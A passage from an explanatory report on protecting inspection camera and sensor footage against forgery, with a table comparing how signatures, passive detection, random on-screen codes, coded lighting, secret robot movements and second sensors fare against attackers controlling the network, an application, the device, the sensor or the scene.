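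Keys, seals and duplicate storage make pictures hard to forge, but they cannot recover missing ones. Copies kept at the site are of little use if one event destroys them all or the building's owner keeps inspectors out. Sending pictures live to their agency's headquarters would preserve everything up to the moment of an attack, but the host country has to permit it.

### The methods against five kinds of attacker

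The table below assumes that the verifier and its secrets are safe, and that the attacker knows which method is in use but controls only the part named at the top of the column. "Detected" means that a test, a proof or the method's design supports this result. "Untested" means that the outcome depends on something researchers have not measured.

A signature cannot reveal tampering once the attacker holds the key or can change the data before signing. Random codes expose looped footage from any source, but no published timing test has shown whether a current forger could paste a live code into the footage and hide the traces before the deadline. Passive detection has not been tested against modified sensors. False data from such a sensor would pass through the camera's own processing, which could cover the usual signs of editing.

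Coded lighting can reveal edits made after recording, but it is unknown whether it can expose an attacker who copies the flicker onto old footage in real time. Random silences protect only the signal entering an active sensor, so they miss later changes to the data. Secret movements catch replays as long as the attacker cannot read the commands, and the proof for dynamic watermarking covers a sensor that keeps reporting false data. A second sensor helps against any attacker who controls only the first, but a staged scene may deceive both.

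| Method | Network | One application | Whole device with its keys | Sensor hardware | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature made in the sensor, with a counter and a time limit | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed if false data enters before signing | Missed |
| Passive detection | Loops missed, some forgeries detected | Loops missed, some forgeries detected | Loops missed, some forgeries detected | Untested | Untested, apart from a robot's face |
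| Random codes on a screen | Loops detected, fast pasting untested | Loops detected, fast pasting untested | Loops detected, fast pasting untested | Loops detected, fast pasting untested | Covered lens detected, staging around the screen missed |
| Coded lighting | Most later edits detected, live copying untested | Most later edits detected, live copying untested | Most later edits detected, live copying untested | Untested | Staging under the lamps missed |
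| Random silences in an active sensor | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Slow attackers detected, fast ones missed |
| Secret movements of a robot | Replays detected if the commands stay secret | Replays detected if the commands stay secret | Missed | Lasting false data detected | Untested |
| Second copy of the same feed | Changes after the branching point detected | Changes after the branching point detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
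| Second sensor on a separate system | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed if the scene deceives both sensors |
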